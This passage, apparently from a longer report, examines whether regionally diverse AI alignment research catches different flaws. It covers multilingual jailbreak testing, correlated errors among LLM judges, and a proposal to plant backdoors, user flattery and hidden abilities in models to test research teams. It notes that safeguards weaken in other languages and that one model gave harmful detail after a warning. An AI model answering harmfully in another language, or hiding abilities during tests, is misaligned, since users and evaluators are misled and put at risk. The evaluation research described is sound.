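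The models may have favoured that text because it was clearer, so researchers need to check whether human judges would make the same choices before calling it a bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable special preference in any model for its own writing. That makes the original result harder to correct. If every model favoured only its own writing, a company could cancel out many of the biases by using several different models, but mixing models doesn't help if they share the same preference.

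Prague has influenced how the group works. The Center for Theoretical Study's *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists six researchers and says they draw on ecology, information theory and the study of complex networks, among other fields. Jan Kulveit, who coordinates the work, has a doctorate in physics from the same university. But he was also a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before co-founding the group, according to MATS's *Jan Kulveit*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, was an early supporter. The group took its main concern from the existing field and many of its tools from local disciplines, although any laboratory in Berkeley could have run its experiment on product descriptions.

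### Mathematical theory in Israel and Australia

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician in Israel, studies what an ideal agent could learn about a world too complicated for it to describe fully. A standard Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses and assumes that one of them is true. A real agent can't do this, if only because the world contains other agents as complex as itself. In the theory Kosoy developed with collaborators, called infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. It then corresponds to a whole set of probability distributions, *C*, and the agent chooses the action *a* with the best worst case:

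maximise over *a* the minimum, over all *P* in *C*, of *E*ₚ[*U*(*a*)].

Here *E*ₚ[*U*(*a*)] is the average value of the action if *P* is correct. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads between 30 and 60 percent of the time. It can take 4 points for certain, or bet and win 10 points if the coin lands heads. A Bayesian agent that settled on 45 percent would bet, because it would expect 4.5 points. Kosoy's agent would take the 4 points, since the bet might be worth only 3.

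Kosoy hopes to use this kind of theory to prove that an AI would learn what its user values and act on it safely. The results so far are theorems about idealised learners. The method is unusual, but little about it seems to depend on being done in Israel. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California supported Kosoy's early work, and much of the discussion of it is in English on the Alignment Forum.

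Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician in Tokyo, developed singular learning theory to explain why the usual statistical formulas fail for neural networks. One reason is that many different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behaviour. Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer then at the University of Melbourne, was among the first to apply the theory to alignment.

A network's possible settings can be pictured as a landscape in which height represents error. Training moves the network toward low ground, and the theory measures how much low ground surrounds each solution. If the volume of settings with an error within *ε* of the lowest point is proportional to *ε*^*λ*, then *λ* is the solution's learning coefficient. For a network with a single parameter *w* and an error of *w*², the low ground is 2√*ε* wide, so *λ* is 1/2. If the error is *w*⁴, *λ* is 1/4 and the valley is much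 flatter. When *ε* is 0.0001, the first valley is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide.

A Bayesian learner with *n* examples balances error against *λ*. Roughly speaking, it prefers the solution with the lowest value of

*nL* + *λ* log *n*,

where *L* is the average error. Suppose a network could learn either a simple rule or a complicated one with an error 0.001 lower and a learning coefficient 5 higher. The complicated rule wins once 0.001*n* is greater than 5 log *n*, which happens at about 54,500 examples. The learner could then switch quite suddenly from one way of solving the problem to another.

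Developers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating, so experiments are needed to show whether similar changes occur in practice. Researchers in Melbourne and at Timaeus estimated the learning coefficient repeatedly while training small language models. They found that changes in the estimate marked distinct stages of training, including one in which a model learned to continue patterns from earlier in a text. Alignment researchers would like to use the same signal to notice when a model starts to pursue an unwanted goal, but that would be harder because nobody knows in advance what such a change looks like.

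The theory was already decades old when Murfet's expertise and Melbourne's mathematicians helped bring the method into alignment research. Its best-funded users are now at Resolution, in Berkeley. The method moved from Tokyo through Melbourne to California, the opposite of the usual direction.

These theorists have ties to their American and British colleagues. Kosoy, Kulveit and Murfet are three of the eight people on the senior editorial board of the Alignment Journal, which pays its reviewers and publishes summaries of their reviews. Its advisers include Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, and Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher. Mathematical papers that are hard to fit into a benchmark can appear in the journal, but they will have many of the same readers as papers from Berkeley.

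### Testing in many languages

Language gives researchers in Singapore, Japan and Nairobi an advantage that doesn't depend on money or access to unreleased models. Models learn many languages from internet text, but much of their safety training is in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations* (2026) reports that safeguards can weaken in other languages, especially those with little written material online. They can also weaken when a user mixes languages or writes one in the script of another. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not recognise it as dangerous in Telugu, even if it knows enough Telugu to answer.

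Singapore's AI safety institute led a test of how safely AI models respond in different languages, with official bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The institutes translated up to 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks into nine languages, and gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model judged whether the answers were acceptable, and people fluent in each language checked its judgements.

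The human reviewers accepted 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, though all were within about 10 to 15 percent of it. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of these prompts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 percent below the best language for one model and 14 percent below for the other.

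The automatic judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese (about 130 in a full set of 699 prompts), 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. In most of these cases, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge's rating reflected only the warning. One user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what kind of hair the test would need, and the judge accepted the answer. A developer who relied on such a judge would probably think a model was safer in Japanese than it is.

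Translation also caused problems. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that machine translation kept slipping into Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct the text heavily. Reviewers also noticed that models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where such refusals would sound rude. A test that counts refusals by searching for phrases like "I can't help with that" could miss many of them.

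The scores are a poor guide to current models. The institutes analysed one run per language and had few reviewers for most languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) had described the test eleven months before the full results appeared in January 2026, so the models were old by then. The problems found with automatic judges will probably stay relevant for longer, because newer tests use them too.

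The questions also came from fewer countries than the languages did. Of the 699 prompts, 48 came from a Japanese dataset and the rest from Meta and MLCommons, an American-based consortium that develops benchmarks. Translating an American question into Kiswahili can show whether a safeguard works in that language, but it won't uncover a danger that only a Kenyan would think to ask about.

An earlier exercise in Singapore let people in the region look for problems themselves. Singapore's media regulator and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, ran it in November and December 2024. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that more than 350 people from nine countries tried to get four language models to produce stereotypes in English and regional languages. Someone who grew up with a local prejudice can recognise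 it in a phrase that looks harmless to an outsider. Such an exercise is harder to repeat than a fixed set of prompts, and its results depend on who takes part. Because this one was about bias, it provides little evidence about whether local testers would find new ways for a model to cause severe harm.

### What the state institutes do

Singapore's institute does the most hands-on research of the participants in the joint test, apart from UK AISI. It designed the procedure, ran the prompts in all ten languages, analysed the results and used Moonshot, a free testing tool from Singapore that other laboratories can download. Japan and Australia ran their own versions in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. Japan's institute also publishes guides to testing, though much of its job is coordinating ministries and companies. South Korea's institute is part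 of a national electronics research laboratory, which gives it easy access to engineers.

Canada's institute mainly funds outside research, and it may soon fund more. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reports that the government has pledged another C$50 million. India set up its institute as a hub that works through universities and other partners. The EU's AI Office is mainly a regulator, but it took part in the language test, as did France's institute. Each participating body reviewed answers in one to three languages, which even a small office can do.

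### Africa and Latin America

Kenya was the only African country in the joint test. It supplied reviewers fluent in Kiswahili, a language in which the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. A company that tested only one model could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about how safe AI is for Kenyan users.

No Latin American country took part, and the ten languages included neither Spanish nor Portuguese, which together have hundreds of millions of speakers in the region. Latin American researchers do publish on frontier safety, sometimes with the large laboratories. Iván Arcuschin of the University of Buenos Aires, for example, led a project with researchers at Google DeepMind on whether the reasoning a model writes down reflects how it reached its answer. Safety researchers in London would be familiar with both the question and the methods.

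## When regional differences count as diversity of method

A team in Buenos Aires that uses London's methods adds to the amount of alignment research, but it may overlook the same dangers as a team in London. Methodological diversity means differences in how researchers frame a problem, how they study it and what they accept as a solution. Two groups that measure a model's honesty with the same set of questions differ very little in method, even if they work on different continents. They would differ much more if one group thought that no set of questions could show whether a model is honest.

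The argument that geographic spread makes the field safer has four premises:

1. Researchers in different regions differ.
2. They differ in method and assumptions, and not only in topic.
3. These differences lead them to miss different problems.
4. Researchers in each region can learn from what the others find.

Regional differences matter only if they are larger than those a funder could find within its own country. It is doubtful that assumptions about risk differ that much between regions, since Dario Amodei and Donald Trump disagree about loss of control at least as sharply as the US and Chinese governments do.

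Regional differences count as diversity of method only when groups study the same problem in different ways. The main objection to counting the differences between China and the West is that the clearest ones are among officials and companies, while researchers in Shanghai and London run many of the same tests.

Even a real difference in method may not change what researchers miss. Two laboratories could set different danger thresholds and still overlook the same backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour). Supporters of the argument need to show that different methods lead to different mistakes, and some flaws may be hard for everyone to find.

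Researchers can learn from another region only if people there publish their findings in a language others read, and those readers accept the findings as evidence. Groups that share papers and software can use one another's results more easily, but contact also spreads habits, so they will probably start to make the same mistakes.

### How much a second programme helps

Suppose two research programmes examine the same models, and each misses any given flaw with probability *p*. If their misses have correlation *r*, the probability that both miss it is

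*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the probability that both programmes miss if their misses are independent. The second is the covariance of their misses, which is the amount their shared mistakes add to that probability. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each programme's result has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance is *r* times that.

With *p* = 0.3, both programmes miss 9 percent of flaws when *r* is 0 and about 26 percent when *r* is 0.8.

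| Correlation *r* | Flaws both miss, out of 100 | Extra flaws the second programme catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.2 | 13.2 | 16.8 |
| 0.4 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| 0.8 | 25.8 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 0 |

A weak second programme can catch more of the flaws that the first misses than a strong one can, if its misses are less correlated with the first's. Suppose the second programme misses half of all flaws, but its misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with those of the first. Both programmes then miss about 17 flaws in 100, compared with 26 if the second were as good as the first but their misses had a correlation of 0.8. (For unequal programmes, the formula becomes *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].) So the fact that Chinese frontier safety research is younger than American research is not in itself a reason to discount it.

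A low correlation can also mislead. Suppose one group studies only cyberattacks and another only biological weapons, and each catches 70 percent of the flaws in its own subject and none in the other. If the flaws are split evenly between the subjects, the correlation between the groups' misses is about −0.54, which looks ideal. Yet 30 percent of flaws still escape, because neither group checks the other's work. The correlation is informative only for flaws that both groups were looking for, so a difference in topic isn't enough to support the argument.

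Some of the correlation between programmes' misses arises because some flaws are harder to find than others. If each programme misses 10 percent of easy flaws and 50 percent of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, the overall correlation is about 0.19 even when the programmes have nothing in common. Only correlation beyond this baseline can be attributed to shared methods.

Nobody has measured *r* for alignment research, either between countries or within one.

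### Why a field might want rival approaches

In a 1990 paper on the division of cognitive labour, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community often does better if some of its members pursue the less promising method, since the hundredth person to join the more promising one adds very little. Suppose 100 researchers have a 65 percent chance of solving a problem if they all use the better method. If they split evenly, the better method has a 60 percent chance of success and the other has a 30 percent chance. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 72 percent. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, that chance drops to 61 percent, which is worse than if all the researchers had used the better method.

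Kitcher also argued that ambition can usefully divide researchers among methods, because someone who picks a less popular method has fewer rivals for the credit. For alignment, this makes researchers' career incentives more important than their location. Professors in Beijing and Berkeley who need papers at the same conferences have reason to choose the methods that reviewers prefer.

In computer models from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods without knowing which was better. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled on an answer faster but were wrong more often, because a few unlucky early results could put everyone off the better method at once. Zollman's example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers dropped it after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and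 they didn't return to it until the 1980s, when it turned out to be right.

Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues later found that this effect disappears under many settings of the model and holds mainly when the better method is hard to identify. Alignment may well have this difficulty, since researchers often can't tell whether a technique has worked. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* describes a similar pattern in earlier research on group problem solving, where fewer links between people can help, especially with complex tasks.

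Regional hubs may even help preserve diversity of method. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated groups whose members differed in ability or in knowledge. Groups did best when people with different abilities were mixed. When members differed in knowledge, groups did best in the long run if people who knew the same things stayed close together, because this preserved the differences between clusters. A hub in Berkeley and a hub in Beijing could each be quite uniform and still keep the field varied, as long as their researchers knew different things, which shared curricula make less likely.

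Helen Longino's philosophy of science gives more weight to criticism. People rarely notice an assumption that all their colleagues share, so they need critics who don't share it. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Longino calls for public venues for criticism, willingness to change in response, shared standards, and rough equality of intellectual authority. For example, a researcher at Anthropic may take for granted that someone can block a dangerous user, while one at Moonshot has good reason to object. The objection helps only if people in San Francisco read it and are willing to change their plans in response.

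The best-known mathematical argument for diversity is weaker than its reputation suggests. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed to have proved that "diversity trumps ability". They simulated problem-solvers looking for the highest of 2,000 numbers arranged in a ring. Each solver had a list of three step sizes and moved whenever a step led to a higher number. A group of ten solvers picked at random did better than a group of the ten best. Hong and Page argued that this happened because the best solvers were too similar to one another.

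The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, reproduced the result but rejected the explanation that differences between the solvers caused the success. If they had, groups with the greatest possible differences should have done better still, but they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson thinks the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

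Thompson's objection to the accompanying theorem matters more for alignment. Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best answer, that some solver can improve on any answer short of the best, and that extra copies of one solver add nothing. These assumptions almost immediately imply that the whole pool will beat any number of copies of its best member. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) goes further, proving under revised assumptions that "ability trumps diversity". The assumption that someone can always improve on the group's answer means, in effect, that different people miss different things. Whether alignment researchers do is the point in dispute, so Hong and Page's theorem can't settle it.

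The value of diversity probably also depends on the task. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier studies found that diversity mattered more when groups estimated a quantity, and ability mattered more when they solved hard technical or mathematical problems. If the same is true of alignment research, drawing researchers from many countries would help more with estimating the probability of a disaster than with proving theorems about idealised agents.

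### Links between American and Chinese researchers

Co-authorship and citation give a rough idea of how separate two research communities are. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) studied almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Because raw counts favour large countries, it compared the links between each pair of countries with what one would expect if countries with the same totals had chosen their partners at random. In 2021, researchers in France wrote 198 papers with colleagues in Italy, which were 5 percent of Italy's joint papers, and 52 with colleagues in Tunisia, which were almost 15 percent of Tunisia's.

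American and Chinese researchers co-wrote more papers and cited one another more over time, but collaboration and citation both grew more slowly than expected from the two countries' output. By 2021, both were well below the expected level. British and German researchers moved closer to the United States and away from China. Researchers in France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both countries.

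*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers, and kept that position. This ranking uses raw counts of joint papers, and China has so many AI researchers that it can rank first while still supplying fewer co-authors than expected for its size. A large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

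Given these findings, American and Chinese researchers may think independently of each other, but American and British researchers are less likely to. However, Gallo and colleagues cover AI research in general, and their data end before most frontier safety research began. Sparse links also don't show independence, because two people can pick up the same method from a website without citing each other.

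### Shared tests and shared models

Researchers who never meet can still miss the same flaws if they use the same benchmark. For example, two teams in different countries might look for 100 flaws using a benchmark that has no questions about 20 of them. Both teams miss those 20, and each misses 10 of the other 80 through its own mistakes. On average, only one or two of those mistakes coincide, so the teams have about 21 missed flaws in common, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.58.

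Most Chinese tests of frontier risks rely partly on American benchmarks, and the Chinese efforts also overlap with one another. Liu and colleagues credit Concordia AI with running the biological and chemical tests in Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report, so that report and Concordia AI's own monitor aren't fully separate sources of evidence. AI Frontiers cites Anthropic's Jack Clark, who saw Shanghai AI Lab's work converging with American and British evaluations in the risks covered and the methods used.

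Chinese companies have converged with Western practice less than the lab has. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that they acknowledge the Western practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but have not adopted it systematically. It suggests that technical practices may be converging even though regulations are not. If Chinese companies copy those tests, they will probably find more flaws in their own models, but few that the original tests would miss.

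Safety researchers also use language models to grade answers, which gives them another shared source of error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then compared the models' answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between each pair of models' errors, which is the same quantity as *r*, averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603.

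If two alignment programmes had that average correlation and each missed 30 percent of flaws, both would miss about 17 percent. Larger numbers help surprisingly little. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent judges is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Difficult items explained only about 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

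Using models from different companies hardly reduced the problem, since pairs from the same company had a correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different companies. Mistral Large 3, from France, and DeepSeek-V3, from China, were one of the three most similar pairs, with a correlation of 0.564. Panels of people did better, with an estimated four to six effective votes out of nine or ten, although Kohli had to treat the human annotators as interchangeable to calculate this.

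*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

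Newer models have the same weakness. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek against human ratings of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. They also tested Jev, a cheaper system that picks from a fixed list of answers without writing any reasoning. On the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the three language models repeated its mistake in 96 percent of their verdicts, compared with the 50 percent expected if errors were independent.

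Open-ended writing is a more disputed case. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different companies' models give strikingly similar answers to creative prompts, and Kohli cites it in support of the findings on judges. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that any two answers to the same prompt will look somewhat alike. Between 20 and 32 percent of answers that expressed different ideas still passed the original similarity threshold. The critique leaves open whether the effect is real.

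This evidence shows that a laboratory in Shanghai with a DeepSeek judge and a laboratory in London with an American one can't assume that either judge will catch the other's errors. It doesn't measure the judgement of human researchers, who can notice that a grade looks wrong. When several national institutes tested models in ten languages, fluent reviewers, whose checks don't depend on a model, found many mistakes by the automatic judge.

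### What the Singapore Consensus agrees on

The Singapore Consensus is the clearest evidence that Chinese and Western researchers share priorities. It began with a meeting in April 2025, and a second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann were lead writers with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI.

Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese organisations: Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Four work at American organisations, three in Singapore and two in Canada. None gives a British affiliation, though Mindermann is at Cambridge and someone from UK AISI contributed. Staff of CAICT, Alibaba and Huawei contributed alongside people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

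The 2025 edition divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds society's resilience, because incidents have shown that prevention alone isn't enough. It treats loss of control as a priority, so Chinese scientists at leading institutions have put their names to a research agenda that includes it.

The drafting process limits what one can conclude from the document. Its writers started from the *International AI Safety Report* and other lists of priorities, sent drafts to the participants and kept points of broad agreement, so any strong disagreement would have been left out. The document also omits policy research, where the regional differences over state power and open models are largest.

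The Singapore document and its starting text are not independent evidence of agreement between regions, because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio and colleagues list Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as senior advisers on the starting text, and all three sit on the Singapore steering committee with Bengio. Casper and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write both documents.

Agreement on priorities can also hide differences in approach. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares how Chinese and Western documents describe the same risks. A 2024 Chinese draft standard mentioned using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft removed the reference. President Biden's executive order on AI described the danger as the extra help a model gives compared with the internet. Measuring that extra help takes an uplift study, while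 a list of questions is enough to test whether a model will discuss such weapons. Researchers using either method could agree that biological risk is a priority.

The Singapore Consensus might make methods more alike, because its writers want it to guide research funding. It includes unusual ideas, such as using AI systems without goals of their own to guard more autonomous ones, which is close to LawZero's plan. But funders who all work from the same list may still neglect ideas that aren't on it.

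Cooperation between rivals also favours common tools. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols and ways to verify what another country is doing are among the safest areas for joint work. Tests for weapons-related abilities are riskier because they involve information that matters to national security. Governments may therefore find it easier to share standard procedures than results on the most dangerous abilities, but standard procedures tend to give everyone the same blind spots.

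### Whether replication is a real check

Sceptics say that using familiar methods in a new place is only replication. If a benchmark measures honesty badly, ten teams using it in ten countries will get the same misleading score, and their agreement will make people trust it more. With a correlation of 0.8, a second programme that costs as much as the first finds only 4 of the 30 flaws the first one missed. A funder might catch more of them by paying someone in Berkeley to try an unpopular idea than by opening an office in another country.

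The case for replication depends on incentives. A flaw can go unreported because the method can't detect it, or because the tester has little reason to look hard or publish bad news, as when a company wants to release its model next week. A laboratory in another country, whose government and local companies would be glad to see an American model fail, has different reasons to look and report, so it can run the same test and find flaws the company missed.

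Different incentives can reduce the number of unreported flaws even when teams use the same method. Suppose a company's team fails to report 30 flaws in 100, including 10 that its method cannot detect and 20 that it would have reported with more effort or candour. A second team with the same method and pressures would leave out much the same 30. A foreign team with the same method would also miss the 10 undetectable flaws, and might fail to report 20 of the other 90 for reasons of its own. If those reasons are unrelated to the company's, both teams will leave out only about 14 flaws, which is about half as many, and the correlation between their omissions will be about 0.26.

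But a rival also has reasons to exaggerate. If two teams each independently raise false alarms about 10 percent of harmless features, someone who believes every alarm will worry about 19 percent of them. To settle which alarms are real, researchers on both sides need some shared standards, as Longino argues. A common benchmark is useful for this, even though it makes the teams more likely to miss the same problems.

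Foreign testers also need access, which they often lack for unreleased models. Being based abroad doesn't guarantee different incentives either, because a foreign company can also be the tester's client, as DeepSeek was when Concordia AI assessed its model.

Replication by researchers with different incentives is probably undervalued as a safeguard against carelessness and concealment, but it can't protect against a mistake in the method itself. A country that offers only this kind of check shouldn't count as a source of methodological diversity.

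### Two schools in one city

One research group in London might attack chatbots with thousands of automatically generated prompts and count how often the chatbots give dangerous responses, while another nearby interviews people whose benefits an algorithm has cut. The first group's methods would be far closer to those of a Shanghai team running the same kind of automated test than to those of the second group.

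Research on AI safety and AI ethics divides in much this way. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on safety, defined fairly narrowly around very capable systems, and 4,226 on ethics.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Models' internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
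| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72 percent of the safety papers. Silva doesn't break the papers down by country, but if 94 percent of a worldwide field relies on automated metrics, no large region can be presenting very different work at these conferences. The figures omit preprints and company reports, where more of the unusual work appears.

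*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) also finds methods that appear only in safety papers or only in ethics papers. Safety papers use sparse autoencoders, unlearning and monitoring of models' written reasoning. Ethics papers involve the people an AI system affects in decisions about it, and examine institutions' openness about their systems.

The two schools seem to miss different problems. Some researchers found that methods for making models less toxic harm speakers of African American English. They published the work as ethics, though many safety researchers would consider reducing toxicity part of their own subject. None of Silva's 2,182 safety papers names a Black community in its abstract. Conversely, only safety papers discuss catastrophic risks or backdoors.

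This partly reflects a difference in topic and partly Silva's definitions, which usually class research on social bias as ethics. The toxicity example is more persuasive because both schools care whether the same technique works. Safety researchers who checked only automated scores could easily have called the technique a success.

The schools are much worse at learning from each other. Most co-authors belong to the same school, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* finds that just 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two. If the 400 best-connected authors stopped publishing, the share of collaborations that stay within one school would rise from 83 to 91 percent. Still, about half of the authors with two or more papers have used terms from both schools.

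Each school also has a reason to discount the other's results. Some ethics researchers think that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some safety researchers think that calls for justice are too vague to turn into changes to a model. A team in Shanghai and a team in London have no such reason to discount each other's benchmark scores, but they may also learn less from them.

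A funder who wants new methods could therefore do more by bringing the two schools in one city together than by opening a third office abroad that runs the usual tests. Location still matters when it changes what researchers can see or have to solve. Kiswahili speakers in Nairobi can spot failures that an English-speaking team can't, and a company that releases its models' parameters needs safeguards that survive tampering. The difference in method here comes from the language or the release policy, which other groups in the same country may not share.

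### How someone could measure the correlation

A funder could estimate *r* by hiding known flaws in a set of models and asking several teams to find them. One model might have a backdoor, another might flatter its users, and a third might hide an ability during tests. At least two teams should come from each country, and one from a different school in the same city. The teams would all look for the same kinds of flaw, work without contacting each other, and report everything they found, including false alarms.

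The important comparison is between pairs of teams from the same country and pairs from different countries. If the correlation is about the same for both, moving research abroad adds effort but no new perspective. If the correlation is clearly lower across borders, the funder still has to find out why. For example, the teams could repeat the exercise with one common benchmark to see how much of the difference came from their choice of tests.

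The exercise would need many flaws for the teams to find. With 100 flaws, a miss rate of 30 percent and a true correlation of 0.4, the estimated correlation for one pair of teams would have a standard error of roughly 0.1. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.4 from 0.8 but not from 0.5. The teams would also need to have done this kind of work regularly, since people who adopt a new method for a competition may not use it well.

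The people who design the flaws could bias the result as well. A designer in San Francisco will tend to plant the dangers people in San Francisco already discuss, so local teams will know where to look. Designers from several countries and from both schools should each contribute some of the flaws. Even then, the exercise would leave out any danger none of them had thought of.
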